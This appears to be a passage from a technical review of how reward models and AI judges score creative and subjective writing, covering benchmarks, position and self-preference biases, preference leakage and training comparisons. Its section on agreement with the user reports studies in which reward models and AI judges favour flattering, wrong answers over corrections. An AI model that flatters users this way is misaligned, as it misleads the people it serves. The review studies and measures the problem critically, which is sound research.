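Among ten off-the-shelf judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people most often, at 73%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70 to 71%, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 58 to 60%. Training on the LitBench pairs helped more than model size did. An 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model reached 78%, as did a small judge trained to output only the letter of the better story.

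Voters did not have to read both stories in a pair, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also reflect humor, timing, social dynamics and the author's reputation. To find out which qualities were associated with more upvotes, the team extracted 32 features from the pairs and fitted a simple model, which predicted the preferred story in 61% of held-out pairs. Characters' inner thoughts, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue predicted a win, while sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building predicted a loss. These are real properties of writing, but the preferences for them reflect the taste of one forum. The team also tested its best reward model on five other writing benchmarks, which mostly contain text written or edited with language models. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

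Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on new stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the reward model's highest-scoring story with its lowest-scoring one. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. The team presents this as support for the reward model. The result is better than chance but far below 78%, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two arbitrary ones. The reward model had learned from stories written by people rather than by language models.

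### Pairs without an obvious mistake

A reward model can score well on many tests by detecting that one answer contains an error. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to remove this shortcut. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative writing prompts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

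Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% agreement with people, and fourteen AI judges without special training averaged 53.9%. The abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for "generative reward models", a term that here covers only trained reasoning judges. That figure is one model's result on the English pairs. The three trained reasoning judges averaged about 65% over both languages.

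| Model | Kind of signal | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained reasoning judge | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Trained reasoning judge | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Trained reasoning judge | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Conventional reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Conventional reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
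| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3-high | Prompted judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. They note that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasizes safety violations, factual errors and instruction following. The drop from that score is too large for noisy labels to explain, because one model can predict 81.8% of the English labels, which shows that at least that accuracy is possible.

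The average of 53.9% is close to chance, but it includes several judges that were not guessing and whose preferences conflicted. On 600 pairs, a judge that guessed would score within four points of 50% about 95% of the time. On the Chinese pairs, o3-high scored 42.0%, well outside that range, so it tended to choose the responses that the annotators liked less. Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 68.7%, clearly agreed with the annotators much more often than guessing would.

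Two of the four conventional reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average uncertain. The large differences between genres are also uncertain because they are based on few pairs. One reward model's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry, for example, matches 2 correct answers out of 11.

### Whether written reasoning helps

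In LitBench, by contrast, a judge's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained it to write a rationale before choosing a story. Only LitBench isolates the effect of the rationale, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. It trained judges on the same stories and votes, with and without rationales. The reward models and reasoning judges in *Beyond Correctness* came from different developers and also differed in their starting models and training data. Reasoning cannot explain the 25-point gap in English between the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning judges, since both reason.

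How a judge learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. In LitBench, the judges learned to imitate rationales written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes 70% of the time. A judge that copies this reasoning may also copy its mistakes, and these judges' 72% agreement is close to GPT-4.1's. The penalty for using rationales was smaller in larger judges, and the largest judges with rationales reached 74%.

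*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ties a judge's reasoning to its verdict. The team started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labeled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed each pair twice, once in each order, and the team kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed. The judge first learned to imitate these analyses, then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, receiving +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. This made reasoning that led to wrong verdicts less likely. The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs, which is a respectable result but does not show that reasoning is necessary.

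Reasoning without training on preferences appears to add little. Across the fourteen prompted judges in *Beyond Correctness*, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using 263 of the same writing pairs. Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% with its reasoning mode off and 63.9% with it on, a difference well within the margin of error for so few pairs.

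### Newer judges

Chen and colleagues also tested several models released after *Beyond Correctness*. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of the writing pairs, Kimi-K2.6 on 55.9% and GLM-5.1 on 59.1%. All three scored below the smaller and older Qwen3-32B, so their greater general ability did not make them better judges of this kind of writing. Part of the shortfall comes from judges changing their verdict when the two texts swap places.

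Giving the judges a rubric barely helped on these pairs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 57.2%, but every other judge stayed about the same or did slightly worse. On one set of research reports, however, a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On a set where the judge had to decide whether a final answer was correct, a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics and reference answers help most when they give the judge something definite to check.

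In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 comparisons, or 72%. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, and only two annotators took part.

A judge's scores can differ from people's in ways that agreement rates don't show. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model score stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, without telling them who or what had written each story. The model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11. On some dimensions, it gave every machine-written story the same score, even though the stories came from different models. A policy trained with GRPO could not learn from such a judge's scores on those dimensions.

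### Which people

A judge that agrees with one group of readers may disagree with another. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all trained in graduate creative writing programs, to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of human and model passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. By majority vote, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the lay readers in 44.0%.

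The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the gap between the groups' preferences nearly closed, and experts preferred the model's passage in 62% of pairs. A reward model trained on first-round choices would have learned to favor prompted AI prose if the choices came from lay readers, or to avoid it if they came from experts.

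Experts agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among 516 college-educated general readers. The experts may have agreed partly because most had trained in the same kind of program.

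If chance agreement is one half, the lay figures mean that two readers chose the same passage about 54 to 61% of the time. The ceiling calculation then gives a maximum accuracy of roughly 63 to 73% for predicting one lay reader's choice. If the crowd workers in the LitBench study agreed with each other as rarely, a reward model that matched individuals 56.4% of the time would have picked the majority's favorite in about 64 to 74% of pairs, which is better but still below 78%.

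### Answers on which raters split

Most preference datasets have too few raters per pair to distinguish a close call from a careless label. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to 50 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations. Twenty-five people judged each item, rating 750 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and comparing 500 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over the available options.

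The team then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and four AI judges. The correlations fell substantially among answers that people rated about equally, and also among answers on which raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models assign clearly different scores to answers that people like equally, so training favors one of them for no good reason.

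Some of this fall is unavoidable, because any imperfect predictor does worse once the easy cases are gone and there is less real difference to detect. The lower correlations still show that a score for a whole test set overstates how well a judge handles close cases, but they do not prove that the models are uniquely bad at judging disputed answers.

Close cases may be common in training, because the answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy and tend to resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. For 79% of the model-prompt pairs, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where randomly paired responses score 0.1 to 0.2. Similar texts can still differ in quality, but a judge comparing them gets few of the obvious contrasts that raise accuracy on a benchmark.

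### Agreement scores and trained policies

Some judges that often agreed with people on a test have failed once a policy trained against them, because a policy in training writes answers unlike those in the test. Researchers can check whether the test score is still useful by training policies with several reward models and comparing the results.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained against them. In one group of nine strong reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on the evaluation used for trained models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 from the reward model with the highest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the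 top reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

The benchmark score was somewhat more closely related to results from best-of-N sampling than to results from PPO. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score also had the lowest best-of-N result, 48.0, while the other eight ranged from 51.2 to 53.8. The nine policies trained with PPO scored so similarly that no measure of the reward models could have predicted much difference between them. The comparison shows that a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark can disappear after training, but it does not show that a reward model with no better than chance accuracy would have done equally well.

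## What changes a verdict when quality does not

Researchers can use an agreement rate to see how often a judge departs from people's choices, but not why. To find the cause, they change one feature that should not matter, such as an answer's place in the prompt or its number of bullet points, and count how often the verdict changes. Changing only that feature is hard. A language model asked to lengthen a condolence note may also make it warmer, and the judge may be responding to the warmth.

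*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting each answer twice. A language model adds the feature to an answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. The judge compares these two rewrites, which both carry whatever traces rewriting leaves. Three people also judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Their judgments are needed to distinguish the judge's own errors from preferences it shares with people.

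### The order of the answers

Researchers test whether the order of two answers affects a pairwise judge's verdict by presenting every pair twice, with the order swapped. A judge that goes only by content picks the same answer both times. A judge that guesses at random picks the same answer twice half the time, and one that always picks whichever answer comes first picks a different answer each time.

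Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, ran this test with 20 models as judges. The judges compared pairs of answers to 100 general requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had given the answers in each pair nearly equal scores. Some pairs included one of the judge's own answers, and the rest contained only other models' answers. For the pairs without the judge's own answer, the team reported how often the judge picked one designated answer in both presentation orders. The table doubles that rate to cover both answers.

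| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, other models' answers | Own answer chosen in both orders | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 67% | 37% | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54% | 12% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19% | −0.229 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 1% | −0.001 |

Llama-3.2-3B picked the same answer in both orders of presentation far less often than random choice would, so position decided almost all its choices. Two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, picked the same answer in both orders for only about 21% of pairs. Neither did significantly better than chance even when one answer was clearly better. Their results may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for a single letter.

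Nearly equal answers, which are common in training, give order the most room to matter.

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judge calls, and a tie removes the effect of order without showing which answer is better. With Llama-3.2-3B, almost every pair would end in a tie and give the policy no training signal. Judging each pair once in random order takes half as many calls and turns the bias into noise that mainly slows learning. But if a developer always puts one model's answers first, the bias consistently rewards that model's style.

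### Length, lists and vague prose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, and three commercial AI judges. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. But on pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Some judges also give high scores to text with no content.

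Part of a reward model's bias toward lists comes from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that favors lists has therefore learned a pattern that is in its data, and more labels of the same kind would not remove the bias.

Jargon is a less simple case. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward bonus of only ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, even this small bonus means the one with jargon always scores higher. The rewritten pairs differ in little else, so a slight preference among annotators can appear as a near-unanimous one in the reward model. Some of the apparent amplification therefore comes from counting which answer scores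 higher and ignoring the margin. The bonus still matters in training if the KL penalty is weak.

The training data does not fully explain the reward model's preferences. Across the five features in the study, people were slightly less likely to choose the rewritten answer with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score that answer higher (+0.36).

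Developers can correct for length in the training data or in the results. They can balance the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, as Fein and colleagues did with Reddit stories. They can also fit a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the two systems and the difference in length, then use it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The same adjustment works for countable features of style, such as headings and lists. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, controls for length, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that this greatly reduces the effect of length.

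This kind of adjustment suits a leaderboard better than a training run. It corrects an average over many answers, but a reward has to be right for each answer, and a fixed deduction per word would penalize answers that need to be long. It also corrects only for measured features, and vagueness is much harder to measure than length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data by taking pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and having GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on these new pairs, in which the answer with the feature always lost. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

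The average covers large differences between features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already favored lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so the new pairs made them favor both too rarely. The method teaches the reward model to penalize a feature rather than ignore it, so it helps only when the model initially favors the feature more than people do.

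### A judge's taste for its own writing

A model that picks its own answer over another may be biased or may have written the better one. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using only pairs of nearly equal quality. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose a designated answer by another model in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer 74% of the time and a designated answer 43% of the time, which gives a self-preference of +0.307.

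Eight of the 20 judges clearly favored their own answers, and nine favored other models' answers. A judge's bias had no clear relation to the quality of its writing. A judge could also be good at recognizing better answers and still favor its own. On pairs with a large difference in quality, LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer 87% of the time, more than any other judge, but it also had the strongest preference for itself. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no self-preference, but only because it judged by position.

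Yang and colleagues say their subtraction also removes general style preferences, but it cannot remove them fully. When neither answer is the judge's own, either one can be the designated answer, so a preference for lists helps the designated answer in some pairs and hurts it in others. A judge that prefers lists and also writes them will therefore still seem to favor itself. The measure also depends on what counts as equal quality. On cases the team chose to be hard, human experts agreed with the two scoring models 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

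Other studies' estimates of self-preference vary with the baseline they use. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *UDA* (2025), which also compared judges with one another, found biases ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. Both studies use the other judges' opinions as the measure of quality, so they also count ordinary differences in taste as self-preference.

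In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average score of 5.78 and other texts 4.92, while Grok 4.3 scored its own texts lower than others. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences between the texts, but labels attributing a text to the judge or to another model did change the scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured quality with separate reference judgments and found less self-preference in larger models, but Yang and colleagues did not find this pattern. The evidence does not support assuming that every judge favors itself or that a more capable judge is fairer, so a developer has to test the particular judge.

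Removing author names stops them from affecting the verdict, but a judge may still prefer a familiar style. Yang and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

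### When the judge also produced the training data

A judge can also favor another model trained on its answers, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, then each judged the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers against the copy trained on Gemini's.

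The leakage score measures how far a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If one teacher gives its student a 62% win rate and the other gives it 38%, the average is 50%, so the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average. The final score is the mean for the two students. With Mistral-7B as the student model, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama.

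The GPT-4o and Gemini comparison also shows how leakage depends on the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% score came from training the student by imitation. The score was 5.2% when the student instead trained with DPO on choices that GPT-4o and Gemini made between pairs of answers. A student can learn a judge's preferences from its choices, but imitation also teaches it the judge's wording and layout.

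The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, so recognition probably did not cause the bias toward them. But a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so each student had a distinctive style. To test whether style caused the bias, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. In a new run with GPT-4o and a later Gemini model, removing features of style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. About half the leakage remained either way, so controlling for style or formatting alone would not have eliminated it.

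Li and colleagues also tested corrections on pairs that people had labeled. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored a related student than wrongly favored its opponent. Without correction, the difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they warned the judge about the bias, 18.7 when they paraphrased the answers, and 15.6 when they asked the judge to reason first. Only an adjustment estimated from a separate set of examples helped much, reducing the difference to 7.3. Paraphrasing did not help here even though rewriting reduced leakage in the earlier test, so its value seems to depend on the judge and the kind of rewriting.

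A panel of judges from different developers is another safeguard. If one of three judges gives its own family's answers a bonus of 0.6, the average score rises by 0.2. Two models from the same series are a poor choice because they still leak 8.9%. Models from different developers can also resemble each other, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave like them, even when those models are not their own. A panel also cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. Whatever the training reward, a developer should measure the trained policy with a reference judge unrelated to the training judge.

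### Agreement with the user

Flattery is harder to study with the same method, because agreeing with the user is often correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that human preference data rewards flattery. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from those features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

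No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The team then wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception, and compared flattering wrong answers with truthful ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

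The 95% figure overstates the effect of flattery alone, because each flattering answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer. The crowd workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their choices measure how well people can tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, rather than how much they enjoy being flattered.

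Later work finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, assessed how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The answer that agreed more strongly was preferred more often than it was rejected, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

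Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user's factual claim was correct. In more troubling cases, where users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether a reward model learns to flatter can therefore depend on who makes the choices and what instructions they follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking preference data for these troubling cases and rebalancing it before training.

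Sycophancy can also begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in one model, came during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify. These results weaken the claim that preference data is the main cause, but it could still contribute indirectly if other preference-trained models wrote some of the example answers and imitation passed on their habits.

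AI judges can add a bias toward flattery. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the commercial judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All three judges showed this bias even though they came from different companies, so a mixed panel of them would probably have kept it. A rubric can introduce it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony can reward agreement over correction, and that policies trained on them became modestly more sycophantic.

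Sharma and colleagues made the reward model's choices somewhat more truthful by starting each conversation it scored with a user's request for truthful answers and the assistant's acceptance. They compared it with the unmodified model by having each pick the best answer from many samples. The unmodified model left much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge choosing from the same samples.

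Human choices are also a poor standard for judging a correction to flattery. Training on the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues created made their reward models disagree with people more often about flattering answers. That would count as a failure for jargon, but it may not for flattery, because people can like an answer that serves them badly.

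## Training experiments comparing pairs, judges and rubrics

To learn which reward signal produces the better model, researchers have to train the same starting model several times, changing only the source of the reward, and compare the resulting models. On subjective tasks, blind ratings by people are the strongest check, and ratings by a model unrelated to the training judge are the next best. High ratings from the training judge or a closely related model are weak evidence that a model is better.

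### Human labels, AI labels and DPO

The best-known early comparison of human and AI feedback is *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which trained one summarization policy on human preference labels and another on labels from a larger language model. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to those from an imitation-trained baseline 73% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 71% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about half the time. Summaries can be checked against a source text, so this result is weak evidence about condolence notes or fiction. AI feedback is now common enough that later experiments mostly compare different forms of it, such as a reward model trained on AI-labeled pairs and a judge that scores each new answer during training.

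Results comparing DPO with reward-model training changed in a similar way. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on the same preference data across a wider set of benchmarks and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Neither comparison shows a large advantage for one algorithm on subjective tasks.

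### A reward model against a judge

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison for creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival and buying a new car.

The team trained their reward model on about four fifths of 7,896 preference pairs and held back the rest for testing. AI agents labeled the pairs. One retrieved examples of popular greetings, a second argued for a greeting and a third against it, a fourth weighed the arguments, and a fifth checked the verdict. The team compared the reward model with a prompted judge that returned 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. To improve the judge's prompt, they had one model write bad greetings that were hard to recognize and another diagnose the judge's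 mistakes. Both the reward model and the judge then supplied rewards for GRPO.

Trained evaluators scored the greetings on language, creativity, emotional resonance, cultural fit and content. A greeting passed if its weighted average score was at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Training | Passed by people, common occasions | Passed by people, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
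| Imitation of good greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitation, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Reward model only | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The human ratings do not support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the judge gives clearly better results. The best policy trained with the judge leads the best one trained with the reward model by 0.4 and 1.2 points. When both start from the same imitation-trained model, the policy trained with the reward model leads by 1.6 and 1.0 points. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each is based on 500 greetings. With that many, gaps of up to about three points could easily be chance. When the judge scored the two policies that started from the imitation-trained model, it passed 96.0% of greetings for common occasions from each, and for other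 occasions it passed slightly more from the policy trained with the reward model.

The clearest difference is that the judge could train the original model directly, while the reward model worked only after imitation training. With the judge, the team also didn't need to label thousands of pairs using five agents. These practical advantages may matter more to a developer than a point or two in the pass rate.

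The pass rate also can't show much of an advantage once 90% of greetings pass. A pass-or-fail reward has the same limitation. If a policy passes 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight outputs contain only passes, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO. The judge was also lenient. On a test set that the team labeled by how often users clicked on and copied each greeting, it accepted 97.7% of the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones.

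*Rewarding Creativity* also used its reasoning judge for stories, which agreed with screenwriters on 68% of test pairs, as a training reward. Li and colleagues took a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining on fiction, taught it to imitate excerpts from published novels, and then trained it with GRPO using the judge's reward. Annotators compared the final model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred its story to the imitation-trained model's 72.4% of the time and preferred the other story 17.5% of the time, with the rest tied. Against a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model, they preferred the final model's story 66.8% of the time and the other story 20.9% of the time.

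Part of that second gap could come from the new method's algorithm, which also gave some rewards more weight depending on the model's confidence. Li and colleagues therefore trained another policy with the same weighting and the Bradley-Terry reward model. Annotators still preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. This is the clearest human-rated difference between a judge and a reward model among the comparisons here.

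But the reward model was a weak baseline. It agreed with the screenwriters on only 54.1% of the test pairs, barely better than chance, whereas conventional reward models reached 78% on the Reddit stories in LitBench. The experiment shows that a reward signal that picks the better story more often can train a better storyteller, but not that written explanations made the difference. Li and colleagues credit the judge's detailed feedback, but the policy never receives it. The judge compares each story with one other story from the group, and the policy receives +1 if its story wins and −1 if it loses, so the judge's reasoning can help only by making that verdict more accurate.

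### What rubrics add

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics as a training signal, mainly in medicine and science. A language model wrote a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge used the list to score answers during GRPO training. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single overall rating from a judge. HealthBench also uses lists of criteria, written by physicians, to score answers in medical conversations. This favors a model that covers many listed points, though in medicine covering them is also much of what makes an answer good.

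In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted a checklist from each user instruction. An AI judge scored pairs of answers against the checklist, with help from small programs for requirements that code could check. The researchers then used the scores to create preference pairs for DPO. The method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five of the study's benchmarks, which no reward model in the comparison did. Scores rose by 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The first two benchmarks test whether an answer meets the stated requirements, the kind of quality a checklist captures best.

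Both previous methods write the criteria before comparing the answers. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge read two answers, describe how they differ and then write criteria for that pair. The judge gives each criterion a weight and a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). A separate calculation then takes the weighted average of the verdicts.

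Suppose a judge compares two notes to Maria on three criteria. The first note offers more specific help (weight 5, verdict +1) but sounds far less natural (weight 3, verdict −2), and the two are equally well organized (weight 2, verdict 0). The weighted average is (5 − 6 + 0) / 10, or −0.1, so the first note narrowly loses. The judge chooses the criteria and weights by following a general written guideline, so a developer can change the standard by editing the text, without retraining anything.

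The judge agrees with the labels more often when it sees the answers before writing its criteria. On RewardBench 2, the full system scored 90.7, compared with 86.2 when the judge had to write its criteria from the prompt alone and 86.1 when it scored each answer separately instead of comparing two.

Jia and colleagues then trained an in-house model in three ways, keeping the starting model and prompts the same.

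| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The average rises by 2.9 points, but nearly three quarters of the rise comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without that benchmark, the average gain is about one point. IFEval and IFScale test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The rubric system's reward includes program checks on such instructions, so some of the gain on these two benchmarks may come from the checks. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding and the closest of the five to a subjective task, the pairwise rubric scored one point lower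 than the reward model. These benchmarks measure general ability, and none measures whether people prefer the trained model's writing.

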